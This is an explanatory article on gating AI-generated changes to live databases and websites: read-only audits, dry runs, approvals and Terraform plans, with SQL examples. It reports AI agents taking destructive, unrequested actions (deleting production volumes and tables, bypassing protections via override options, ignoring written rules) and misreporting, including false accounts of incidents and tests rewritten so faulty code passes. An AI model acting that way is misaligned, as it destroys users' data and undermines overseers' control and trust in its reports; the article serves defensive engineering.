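# Read-only audits and dry runs before AI-generated changes to live databases and websites

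## What is checked before an AI's change runs, and why

Software teams check a change to a database or website before it takes effect, because mistakes are often much easier to correct then than afterwards. The checks include simple queries on the real data, a full rehearsal, a review of a sample and a person's approval. They matter more now that companies let AI systems write to the databases and websites their customers use. An AI can draw up tens of thousands of changes before a person has read a hundred, and it can carry out a destructive one in seconds.

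PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records, lost its database in this way. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to 24 April 2026, and the founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, an AI programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, the AI found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

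To delete the volume, the AI needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The AI deleted the volume with one request to Railway. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place, so the request deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require a person to confirm it.

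When Crane asked the AI for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume. A language model's later account of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, but Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the token, the request and the instant deletion. Deleting the volume through Railway's web dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since given the programming interface the same delay. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

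PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). However, Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that PocketOS was using the AI on live infrastructure and had permanently lost the data from the intervening months. Techzine also reported that recent data could not be fully recovered. The disagreement about where the AI was working matters because, on Crane's account, the company had put it in a test environment, and the separation from live systems failed.

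Discrepancies like these are common. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 and found another 2 that the sources contradicted.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, for example to run commands or database statements. The *live system*, also called production, is the database or website that real users depend on. A *change set* is the complete, fixed list of changes that the AI proposes. For a database, it might be a file with one line per record, giving the record's number, current value and proposed value. Railway's dashboard has a similar feature, which Abdelwahab calls staged changes. The dashboard collects changes in a list, and the user reviews the differences and can remove individual items. No change takes effect until the user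 presses a button.

A *transaction* is a group of database changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. *Transactions*, a section of the PostgreSQL database manual, gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The payment needs four updates, to both their balances and to the totals of their bank branches. Without a transaction, Alice could lose $100 that Bob never received if the computer failed halfway through. Grouping the updates in a transaction means that such a failure cancels all of them. A *commit* makes the changes permanent, and other users see none of them until then.

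*Rollback* before commit cancels the transaction and leaves the data unchanged. People also use the word for restoring an earlier state after commit, which is harder because it needs a backup or a record of the old values, and other people may already have acted on the new ones.

By default, PostgreSQL wraps each statement in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, unless the program has opened a transaction itself. If an agent sends a delete statement without first opening a transaction, nobody can check the result and cancel the deletion before it is committed. An open transaction would not have helped at PocketOS, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database.

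An *invariant* is a condition that must hold before and after a change, for example that every order belongs to a customer. A *trigger* is a rule stored in a database that automatically makes further changes when data is written. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, so an error in either one rolls back both. A trigger can set off other triggers, with no direct limit on the number of levels.

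### The order of a gated change

A *gate* is a check that a change set must pass before it can run. With gates in place, a change goes through six steps.

1. The agent proposes a change. It can read the live data but holds no credential that would let it write.
2. Software fixes the change set by writing the proposal out in full and locking it against edits. An instruction such as "tidy up the categories" is not yet a change set, and neither is a script that works out its changes only when it runs.
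3. The team audits the change set. A *read-only audit* queries the live data about the proposal without being able to alter anything, a *dry run* previews what the change would do without leaving it in place, and a *sample audit* inspects some items in order to judge all of them.
4. A person approves this exact change set, with the audit results in hand.
5. A separate program executes what the person approved and nothing else. It may do so in steps, with a check before it makes each step permanent or extends it, which is *staged execution*.
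6. The team verifies the outcome by querying the live data again and comparing it with the change set.

A change set that fails an audit goes back to the agent, and the revised version goes through the checks again as a new change set. *AgenticDB (2026)* describes a similar loop, in which a language model proposes database settings and a validator checks them using fixed rules and no language model. The validator confirms that each setting exists, that its value has the right type and is within the permitted range, that the hardware can support it, and that it doesn't conflict with other settings. Rejected proposals return to the model for revision, and only valid ones reach the component that applies them. The validator also converts values into standard units, so in a system like this the version to lock and approve is the validator's output.

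Part of the protection comes from the order of the steps. If the team audits a proposal before locking it, the agent can still change what was audited. If a person approves the proposal before the audit, they have only the agent's description to go on. At PocketOS, the agent proposed and executed the change in a single step, so there was no proposal to examine beforehand. Railway did have a reviewable list of changes and a delay on deletions, but the agent's request went to an older interface that had neither. Checks work only if every route to the live system passes through them, so Wang and colleagues advise builders to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach.

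### Five kinds of error

A *wrong target* error applies a change in the wrong place, as when an agent means to clear a test copy but clears the live database. PocketOS is one case. Another occurred in July 2025 at the company SaaStr, where Replit's coding agent deleted the live database. The report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing a database.

Wang and colleagues tested that explanation by rebuilding the situation offline. The project's automatic tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The destructive command was the one that runs the tests, so a reviewer who saw only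 the command would have had no reason to object.

In the catalogue, 72 incidents did real harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common cause was a wrong target, with 23 of the 72. Unchecked authority was second, with 21. This category covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. The catalogue's wrong-target label is somewhat broader than the term here, since it also covers payments of the wrong amount.

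A change has the *wrong scope* when it reaches the right place but affects more or fewer records than it should. For example, a database statement with a missing condition might update every row of a table instead of one supplier's rows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all of the project's code. Counting the affected records will often expose this kind of error, if someone knows roughly what the count should be.

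A *wrong value* error leaves the right records in the wrong state. For example, the agent may misread a unit and enter an amount a thousand times too large, or delete files that the user wanted archived. The change can still be in the right place and affect the right number of records. To detect the error, someone has to know the correct value, which the database often does not contain.

An *unexpected side effect* is an unlisted change caused by a listed one. Inside a database, the usual cause is a trigger. Outside a database, links between files can also cause side effects, as in a September 2026 incident that TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts. A developer had asked an AI agent to rebuild a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The old test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere, and these pointed to the live files.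 The agent's clean-up followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of these were due for deletion, and 48,218 were live. The clean-up also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's version history, which might have been used to restore the live files.

The last kind is a change that was right when the agent proposed it but no longer is. For example, an agent might propose hiding a product's page because the product is out of stock, and a delivery might arrive before the change runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe (2026)* connects this to a long-known database hazard, in which a program that reads data and writes later in a separate operation may act on facts that someone else has changed in between. An approval given for a state of the data that has since changed is called a *stale approval*. Not every change in the data invalidates a proposal,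 however. A new price for the out-of-stock product would not weaken the case for hiding its page.

### What public reports show

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of how agents misuse access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most (205) came from issue pages on GitHub, where programmers report faults in software, and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a flaw with no demonstrated impact.

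The researchers first read 100 of the reports themselves and defined categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which also cross-checked the labels on the first 100. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. One report can carry several labels, so the counts overlap.

| Label | Reports (of 290) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The agent deletes files when the user asked it to rename them |
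| Wrong scope | 50 | Asked to find a file in the project, the agent searches the whole home directory |
| Uninformative approval prompt | 31 | The prompt shows a routine-looking command that runs code hidden in a script |

"Wrong goal" has no exact counterpart among the five kinds of error because it describes what the agent was pursuing, not what was wrong with the resulting change. Zhong and colleagues use it both for deleting files instead of renaming them, which leaves the right files in the wrong state, and for rewriting a test so that faulty code passes, which alters the wrong file. Someone auditing a change set can see the error in the change, but not the goal behind it.

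The approval prompts failed because they showed the command but not its effect on the files. In another 80 reports, nobody reviewed the command because the user had set the agent to run without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, and add that users often approve everything blindly.

They also recorded whether the victims could undo the harm. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attack in which recoverability is known, 40% were unrecoverable, with 23% ending in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The 40% figure probably overstates the share among all such accidents, because people have less reason to write publicly about a file they restored in a minute. It also concerns files on personal computers, where a deletion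 can't be rolled back as a transaction and many users have no backup. A well-run database should have both protections, though PocketOS nearly lost three months of data.

In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in a further 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. An agent's report of success is therefore a poor substitute for querying the data after a change. Zhong and colleagues concluded that users need to see effects rather than commands, and later built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for review.

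These counts cannot give a failure rate, which is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all runs, because public reports cover an unknown share of the harmful runs and don't give the total number of runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in its own catalogue of 487 records, since controls that hold are seldom reported and some publishers disclose far more than others. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm. Excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%, so the figure depends too heavily on the choice of sources to measure how dangerous agents are. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety carries a similar warning that its reports cannot establish how often events occur.

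The same caution applies to trends. Wang and colleagues' catalogue lists 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more error-prone, but it is at least as likely that many more people were using them with wider permissions and that the press reported more of the accidents.

In 108 replications by Wang and colleagues, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. These rates apply to situations built around a known hazard. Estimating a rate for everyday use would also require knowing how often agents meet such hazards, which cannot be learned from incident reports. But the reports are evidence that each kind of failure happens in practice, which is enough to decide what to check for.

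### The shop example

For example, an online shop with 200,000 products might ask an AI to improve its catalogue. The AI proposes a new category and new page text for each of 40,000 products from 100 suppliers. The change set has one line per affected product, which gives the product's number, its current category and text, and the proposed ones. The other 160,000 products should not change.

Forty of the proposed changes are wrong, all for garments from one supplier that uses its own size codes. The AI read the codes for children's sizes on these garments as adult sizes, so it filed them under adult clothing and wrote page text to match. The changes for the supplier's other 160 products are correct, as are all the changes for the other 99 suppliers.

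The 40 lines with wrong values make up 0.1% of the change set but 20% of that supplier's products. Each line names a real product, puts it in an existing category and has fluent text, and the total number of changes is what the shop expected. Nothing in the shop's database distinguishes these lines from the 39,960 good ones unless somebody has recorded what the supplier's codes mean.

The other kinds of error could also occur in the same project. The program might write to the live catalogue instead of the copy the shop meant to use for testing, or a condition that is too broad might give all 200,000 products new text. A trigger on the category field might enter thousands of products in a discount campaign. A supplier might withdraw a product after the AI has written its new page but before the page goes live. A reviewer who checked every line against the supplier's code list would find the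 40 mistakes, but at thirty seconds a line this would take about 333 hours.

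## Read-only audits of live data

A read-only audit queries the real data because a test database of invented products cannot show how many live products a proposed change would affect. Because the audit cannot write to the database, it is safe to run and repeat before anyone has approved the change.

A command that sounds read-only can still change a database. In late July 2026, a developer connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which lists the differences between two versions of a database's structure and is part of Prisma, a tool for managing that structure. To work out one of the versions, the command can use a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from a folder of past changes. The agent gave the live database's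 address as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

According to the developer's Reddit post, recounted by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the losses included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 of the site's main entries. Two tables vanished completely because the outdated folder of past changes did not contain them. The agent noticed and reported the damage, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

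Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog, that many hosting companies do not allow this, so developers enter an address by hand. Prisma's *shadow database* documentation page warns that using the live address there might delete all the data. The warning did not prevent the accident, but if the account had lacked permission to drop tables, the attempt would have failed with an error message.

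### Three ways to prevent writing

The simplest way to keep an audit read-only is to tell the model not to write. The SaaStr project gave Replit's agent such a rule in an instruction file, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, calls such a rule "a request, not a lock". Tianzhou's company sells database controls, but the point doesn't depend on its product. A model weighs an instruction against everything else it has read, including error messages from its tools. Madden notes that some of these messages include the option that overrides a protection. One agent that was asked to change a single field used such an option and dropped 87 tables from the live database, because its settings file pointed there.

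A filter on the text of commands sits between the agent and the database and blocks anything that looks like a write. If it only searches for words, it will block a harmless search for product pages that contain "delete". It will also let through `npm run db:push`, the command in Tianzhou's account of the SaaStr loss, which contains no database statement at all. Even a statement that appears to read can write. In PostgreSQL, the following one deletes every product and then returns the number deleted:

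```sql
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM products RETURNING id)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone;
```

A filter therefore has to parse each statement, breaking it into its parts as the database does. A stricter design accepts no statements from the agent. *How we let Claude debug our production FMS in minutes*, by the trade software company Wove, describes an agent that fills in a form with a table, columns and conditions. A program checks each name against the database's list of tables and columns, then writes the query. The form has no field for deletions. It also doesn't support subqueries (queries inside other queries), so it can't express some useful audits.

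The third way is to give the agent a database account without write permission. The database checks permissions on every statement, whoever sent it and however it is worded. PostgreSQL has a ready-made role for this, `pg_read_all_data`. Supabase, a database hosting company, offers a connector for AI tools with a read-only mode that uses a read-only account. The mode also disables tools that could make changes by another route, such as those that restore or pause a project. The account alone would not block these tools, because its permissions cover only the database. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the storage through the hosting company. Supabase recommends read-only mode, but users have to add it to the connection address. They also have to name a single project there, or the agent can reach every project in the organisation.

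An instruction can make attempted writes rarer and a filter can stop many of them, but only a read-only account still blocks a write when the model makes a mistake and the filter misses it. Teams can use all three, as long as they rely on the account to keep the audit safe.

### What a read-only session still allows

"Read-only" has a narrower meaning in database manuals than in everyday speech. A program can declare a transaction read-only, and PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* and Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* describe what such a transaction cannot do. A team can also query a *standby*, a second server that continuously copies the live one. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* gives the rules for these queries.

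| Action | Read-only transaction, PostgreSQL | Read-only transaction, MySQL | PostgreSQL standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change rows in ordinary tables | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Change rows in temporary tables | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Create, alter or drop tables | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Start a new transaction that can write | Allowed, if the account may write | Allowed, if the account may write | Refused while it remains a standby |

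Temporary tables are private to one session, so changes to them do no harm. The last row of the table is more serious, because any transaction can override a session's read-only default. An agent that can send any text can also end a read-only transaction and start a read-write one. Wove's agent cannot do this because it sends only the form.

A read-only audit can still lead to changes, even on a standby. If the live server fails and the standby takes over, sessions already open on the standby stay connected and can start to write. Functions run on a standby can write to other databases or act outside the database. On the live server, a read-only transaction can send a notification to other programs, one of which might respond by changing something.

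An account without write permission closes most of these gaps, but in PostgreSQL it can still cause a write by calling a function set to run with its owner's permissions. A read-only transaction would block that write, which is a reason to use both.

Restrictions can also hide data from the audit. Some databases have row-level rules that limit which rows each account can see, and `pg_read_all_data` does not bypass them. An audit under such rules may count only 180,000 products in a table of 200,000 without giving an error. An administrator can exempt the audit account from the rules.

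### Auditing the shop's change set

Before the audit, a loading program with its own account copies the shop's 40,000 lines into a separate table called `proposed`. It has to do this first, because PostgreSQL refuses to create even a temporary table inside a read-only transaction. The audit then opens with this line:

```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ READ ONLY;
```

Under "repeatable read", every query in a transaction reads the data as it stood at the first query. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, a delivery or price change between two queries could make their results inconsistent.

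To confirm which database it is connected to, the team next runs a query that returns the database's name, the server's network address and whether the server is a standby. The team then compares the results with a written list.

```sql
SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), pg_is_in_recovery();
```

The database's name alone is little proof that the query reached the right one, because test and live databases often share a name. The team should also run the query with the settings of the program that will later execute the change, since auditing the right database doesn't help if that program connects to a different one. Agents can pick up a database address without looking for it. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a software company traces a loss to a settings file in the agent's working folder, which automatically supplied the live database's address.

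Madden describes an automatic check of this kind in Prisma 8, the version his article promotes. Each database stores a marker for the version of its structure, and Prisma will not run a planned change if the marker differs from the version the change was written for. This stops many changes aimed at the wrong database. However, a test copy and a live database with the same structure would carry the same marker, so the check cannot replace the address as a way to tell them apart.

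**How many rows match?** The first query below counts the lines and the distinct products in them, and the second counts the lines that match a real product.

```sql
SELECT count(*), count(DISTINCT product_id) FROM proposed;

SELECT count(*)
FROM proposed c JOIN products p ON p.id = c.product_id;
```

All three numbers should be 40,000. If the number of different products is lower, some product has two proposed changes, and the outcome may depend on which runs last. If the second query returns 39,990, ten lines refer to products that do not exist.

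**What are the old and new values?** Each line of the change set records the product's category as the AI read it. The following query lists the products whose category in the database is different, either because the AI misread the data or because someone has changed the category since.

```sql
SELECT p.id, c.old_category, p.category, c.new_category
FROM proposed c JOIN products p ON p.id = c.product_id
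WHERE p.category IS DISTINCT FROM c.old_category;
```

The result should be empty. A second listing can group the lines by old and new category, which reduces 40,000 lines to perhaps a few hundred pairs that a person can read. The full texts may be too large to list in one query. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a read-only query tool for AI models that cuts off results above 10 megabytes. At 500 characters per text, the old and new texts of 40,000 products total about 40 megabytes, so the tool would omit roughly three quarters of them. It marks a shortened result as partial, but an audit program that ignores the mark would pass about 30,000 lines that it never received. The program should therefore compare the number of rows it receives with the number it expects.

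**Do the invariants hold?** The shop has a rule that every product belongs to an existing category. This query counts the lines that would break it:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM proposed c LEFT JOIN categories k ON k.name = c.new_category
WHERE k.name IS NULL;
```

Other invariants concern the whole catalogue, so the query has to compute the catalogue's state after the changes. The query below uses each product's new category if the change set has one and its current category otherwise, then lists the categories that would have no products.

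```sql
SELECT k.name FROM categories k
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM products p LEFT JOIN proposed c ON c.product_id = p.id
  WHERE COALESCE(c.new_category, p.category) = k.name);
```

The team should also run the same test on the current data, because an old database often already contains rows that break its rules. If 12 categories are empty today and 15 would be empty afterwards, the proposal would add three. These queries check every row, so they will find even one bad row among 40,000, as long as it breaks a rule that someone has written down.

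Reviewing the change set alone cannot reveal products the AI left out, so the audit has to start from the request, which covered every product of the 100 suppliers. Here, the table `requested_suppliers` lists those suppliers, and the query returns any of their products that have no proposed change.

```sql
SELECT p.id
FROM products p
JOIN requested_suppliers r ON r.supplier_id = p.supplier_id
LEFT JOIN proposed c ON c.product_id = p.id
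WHERE c.product_id IS NULL;
```

A person should fill that table from the original request. If the audit takes its list of suppliers from the change set instead, it will miss any supplier the AI overlooked. The reverse query finds proposed changes to other suppliers' products, which show that the scope is too wide.

In the example, the change set passes all of these checks with 40 children's garments still on their way to adult clothing. The old category does not help, because the supplier's garments all sit in a broad "Clothing" category, and thousands of correct lines make the same move from there to adult clothing. But suppose that somebody at the shop had entered the supplier's own list of size codes in a table, with the age group that each code stands for, and that each clothing category also had an age group. The audit could then compare the two:

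```sql
SELECT c.product_id
FROM proposed c
JOIN products p ON p.id = c.product_id
JOIN size_codes s ON s.supplier_id = p.supplier_id AND s.code = p.size_code
JOIN categories k ON k.name = c.new_category
WHERE s.age_group <> k.age_group;
```

This returns the 40 wrong lines without anyone reading the whole change set. The effort goes into realising that the code list matters and obtaining it.

### Auditing web pages

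A web page combines text from the database with templates, discounts, taxes and stored copies of older versions, so customers can see errors on the page even when the database is correct. A website audit therefore loads pages as a browser would and reads the finished, or *rendered*, result.

Before the change, the audit program can request every link in the 40,000 proposed texts to confirm that each leads to a working page. It should check the page's content as well as the status code, the number a server returns to report success or failure, because some sites return a success code with a message that the product does not exist. If a proposed text mentions a price, the program can compare it with the price on the current page, which includes any discount.

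If the shop's page addresses contain the category, moving a product from "clothing" to "adult clothing" would change its address. Links from the other 160,000 products, search engines and old emails would then break unless the old address redirects to the new one. The audit can list the old addresses and confirm that the change set includes a redirect for each, with no two redirects pointing at each other. After the change, the program requests the old addresses again and checks where they lead.

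Loading a page can change data on a badly built site, for example if a plain link deletes an item or empties a shopping basket. The audit program should so browse without logging in, or with a login that has no editing rights. At five pages a second, checking 40,000 pages takes about two hours and 13 minutes.

### What real data reveals

Developers usually write test data to fit the rules they have in mind, whereas live data has built up under rules that people have since changed or forgotten. The shop might have prices from an older system stored as "12,50" instead of "12.50", or products added before it recorded sizes. The query on size codes would skip any garment without a code, because there is nothing to match. Developers would miss this problem if they tested the query only on a catalogue with every field filled in, but a separate count of garments without a code would reveal it.

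A query that runs quickly on 200 test products may exceed a time limit on 200,000 real ones. Google Cloud's tool, for example, stops queries after 30 seconds by default.

Several companies have published accounts of giving AI read-only access to live data. *When writing the code is the easy part* (Mun, 2026) describes the arrangement at Envoy, which makes systems for office visitors and building access. An engineer requests access, a person approves it for a short time, and the AI queries read-only copies of the data through an internal tool. If a safety step cannot run, the request fails. Mun, an engineering manager at Envoy, writes that the AI can now work through a risky change using the "shapes and volumes" of the real data before anyone runs it, which let the company start work it had postponed for a year or more.

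Wove reports that its agent has read the live database for months without deleting anything. In its example, the agent took 90 seconds to find that a customs entry had failed a check because the invoice and the packing list gave different customs codes for the same cable. This job had previously taken two to three hours. Intercom, a customer service software company, lets Claude run Ruby code against a copy of its live data, with critical tables blocked and every use logged. Ruby can do much more than query a database, so the read-only copy is only part of the protection in a design like this.

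These are the companies' own accounts, and two come from posts that also advertise jobs or early access to a product. None includes counts of the errors the AI missed or the false alarms it raised. The accounts are good evidence that the arrangement is practical but weak evidence of how many bad changes it prevents. They are also mostly about finding faults in running systems, not auditing a change set.

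### False values and shared misunderstandings

A query can check a value against a rule or another value, but not against the real-world fact it is meant to record. Wove's agent found the customs error because two documents gave different values for the same fact. If the database holds only one record of a fact, an audit can't catch an error this way.

An audit by the AI that wrote the change set is weaker still. Suppose the shop asks the AI to check its own work, and the AI fills in the table of size codes from its own reading of them. It will record the children's codes as adult sizes again, and the query will return no rows because the AI has repeated its mistake. A second AI model might avoid the mistake or might misread the codes in the same way. The source of the facts matters more than who writes the query. The first AI's query would find the errors if it used the supplier's list,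 while a person who guessed at the codes could miss them.

A fixed-rule validator avoids part of this problem because its rules do not depend on how the model interprets a particular case. The validator in *AgenticDB* rejected an operating system setting that did not exist on the machine. It also rejected a real MySQL setting that would have invalidated a speed test by changing how transactions behaved. That check took less than a hundredth of a second and saved about 90 seconds of applying, testing and undoing the setting.

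The same system approved a combination of two PostgreSQL settings that prevents the database from starting, and the conflict was discovered only at the restart. PostgreSQL's documentation describes this conflict, and the paper mentions it as a known danger. A fixed-rule validator can therefore miss even problems that its builders know about if no rule covers them. The paper reports individual cases, not the share of bad proposals that the validator catches, so it doesn't show how often the validator misses them.

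Prisma 8 attaches checks to each step of a structural change. Before adding a column for phone numbers, for example, it runs a query to confirm that the column is missing, and afterwards it runs another to confirm that the column exists. These queries detect a step that failed or had already run, but they don't show whether the team needed a different column.

### Old copies and effects of writing

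A standby is always slightly behind the live server, so the same query can give different results on the two. If a supplier withdrew a product a minute ago, the standby may still list it as on sale. The audit can estimate the delay with this query:

```sql
SELECT now() - pg_last_xact_replay_timestamp();
```

A check of the standby's delay returns the time since the live server committed the last transaction that the standby has copied. This figure also grows when the live server is idle, so a large value warrants investigation but doesn't prove a delay. For facts that change by the minute, such as stock, the team can repeat a few short queries on the live server.

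Even a perfectly current copy cannot show what happens when data is written. No action that PostgreSQL allows on a standby can set off a trigger, and queries that only read a table do not set off its triggers on the live server either. Every audit query could pass, and a trigger could still put thousands of products in a discount campaign after the change. An audit can at least find out that such a trigger exists:

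```sql
SELECT tgname FROM pg_trigger
WHERE tgrelid = 'products'::regclass AND NOT tgisinternal;
```

A person can then read the trigger's code. Seeing its effect on these 40,000 products takes a dry run.

### Load and personal data

Audit queries compete with customer traffic for the live server's resources. Wove limits each query to 1,000 rows and a maximum running time, which protects the live system but means that reading the whole change set takes at least 40 requests. Running the audit on a standby takes most of the load off the live server. But when the live server removes old versions of rows that a query on the standby still needs, the standby must either cancel the query or pause copying and fall further behind. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, heavily updated tables soon lead to cancelled queries. A setting can make the live server keep the old versions longer, but its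 tables may then grow as outdated rows accumulate. A cancelled audit query should count as a failed check, not as evidence that the data is correct.

Read-only access also does not keep data private. In the forum thread *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, about the discussion software Discourse, a reply warns that an AI with such access could read personal messages, internet addresses and API keys. API keys are especially dangerous because an agent that reads one may be able to write through another system, as happened at PocketOS. An audit account should therefore have access only to the tables it needs. The shop's audit needs products, suppliers and categories, but no customers, orders or passwords.

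When an audit does need personal records, the team can mask them. Envoy's tool replaces sensitive values with stand-ins before the data reaches the model. It always uses the same stand-in for the same person, so the model can link a person's records without being given their identity. Masking also hides some errors. If addresses are masked, the model can still check whether two records agree, but it can't detect a postcode that belongs to a different city.

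## Dry runs and how closely they match the real run

A dry run previews a change without leaving it in place, and it can reveal side effects that a read-only audit misses. Many command-line tools have a dry-run option. The file-copying program rsync, for example, can list the files it would copy without copying them.

The table lists the main kinds of preview roughly in order of how much of the real run they reproduce, from least to most.

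| Kind of dry run | What the result rests on | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| A model's prediction | The command's text and the model's general knowledge | Nowhere |
| A plan from recorded state | A record of existing objects, updated by looking them up | Nowhere in the infrastructure |
| The database's estimate | Statistics from a sample of the table | Nowhere |
| Execution followed by rollback | The change itself, on live data | The live database, until the rollback |
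| Execution on a full copy | The change itself, on copied data | The copy |

Previews that execute the change match the real run more closely, because the database produces the side effects and nobody has to anticipate them. But they need write permission somewhere, and a setup mistake can turn the preview into the real run. A read-only preview avoids this risk, but it has to predict the outcome and can be wrong.

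### A model's prediction

The simplest preview is an AI model's prediction of what a command would do. In *Dry-Run*, a programming tutorial, a model writes an exact command, then predicts its effects, how many items it would affect, and how hard it would be to undo on a scale from 1 to 5. A fixed rule blocks any command rated 4 or higher, and the model reviews the rest. No command reaches a real system.

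One of the tutorial's tasks was to delete from a live table all users who had signed up more than 30 days earlier. The model predicted a loss of about 1,000 rows, but this was a guess because it had no table to count. At an established company, the command could delete nearly every user. The model did rate this deletion 5, and the rule blocked it. However, it rated an email to 50 customers 1, although nobody can take back a sent email, and an extra line in a notes file 2. The review then rejected both, even though the note was harmless. A few tasks with Llama 3.3, an older model, show how such predictions can fail but not how often current models get them wrong.

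In *DIAGDBENCH*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write scripts meant to cause faults in test databases. One kind of script failed because it relied on locks on individual rows to stop other users from reading the table, and all the reads succeeded. The researchers had to run the scripts to find out which ones worked.

A prediction can repeat the mistake behind the proposal, just as an audit by the AI that wrote the change set can. The prediction can still be a useful list of things to check, such as a possible trigger on the category field.

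### A plan from recorded state

HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure such as servers, networks and databases. Users write a description of the infrastructure they want, and Terraform works out the steps. It relies on a *state file*, which links each item in the description to a real object. In HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, for example, the item `foo` represents the server `i-abcd1234`. By default, the file is in the folder where the user runs Terraform.

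The command `terraform plan` computes a preview in three steps, which HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out:

1. Terraform looks up the objects in the state file and updates its record of them.
2. It compares the written description with this record.
3. It lists the changes that would make the objects match the description.

The list marks each object that Terraform would create, change, destroy or replace, and ends with a count such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

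A Terraform plan is especially useful when a small edit has a large effect. Terraform cannot change some settings on an existing object, so when someone edits one, it deletes the object and creates a new one. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, editing a single secret value causes such a replacement, and the plan reports one object to add and one to destroy. If the object were a database, the plan would still count it as one object, regardless of how many rows it contained.

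Terraform's plan can be wrong when its state file is incomplete, because Terraform does not search the cloud account for objects missing from the file. If the file is empty, the plan proposes to create everything in the description, even if all of it already exists. Missing permissions can have a similar effect. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes plans that propose to create existing objects again because Terraform's account could not read them. An account with too little read access is therefore safe but can make the preview wrong.

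Looking up every object also takes time and counts against the cloud provider's request limit. HashiCorp's *Google API Error 429 Quota exceeded for Queries* describes automatic previews of a large infrastructure that exceeded Google's per-minute limit. Users with many objects often turn off the lookup with `-refresh=false`. Terraform then bases the plan on its old record and misses any changes made outside Terraform.

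The plan cannot show values that the cloud provider will assign during the real run, such as a new server's identifier, so it marks them "known after apply". It also cannot test most of the provider's own rules. One user of Genesys Cloud, a call centre service, had a plan to add a prepared reply to a library, but the real run failed because the library already held its maximum of 200. Carnell (2024), in *Legacy Dev Forum Posts*, replied that the plan only reads whether a record exists and does not let the service validate the change.

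A run that fails partway through can leave the system in a state that no preview showed. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* warns that Terraform does not automatically undo completed steps when it hits an error. If a correct plan to create ten objects fails after six, those six stay in place, and the team has to fix the cause and run Terraform again.

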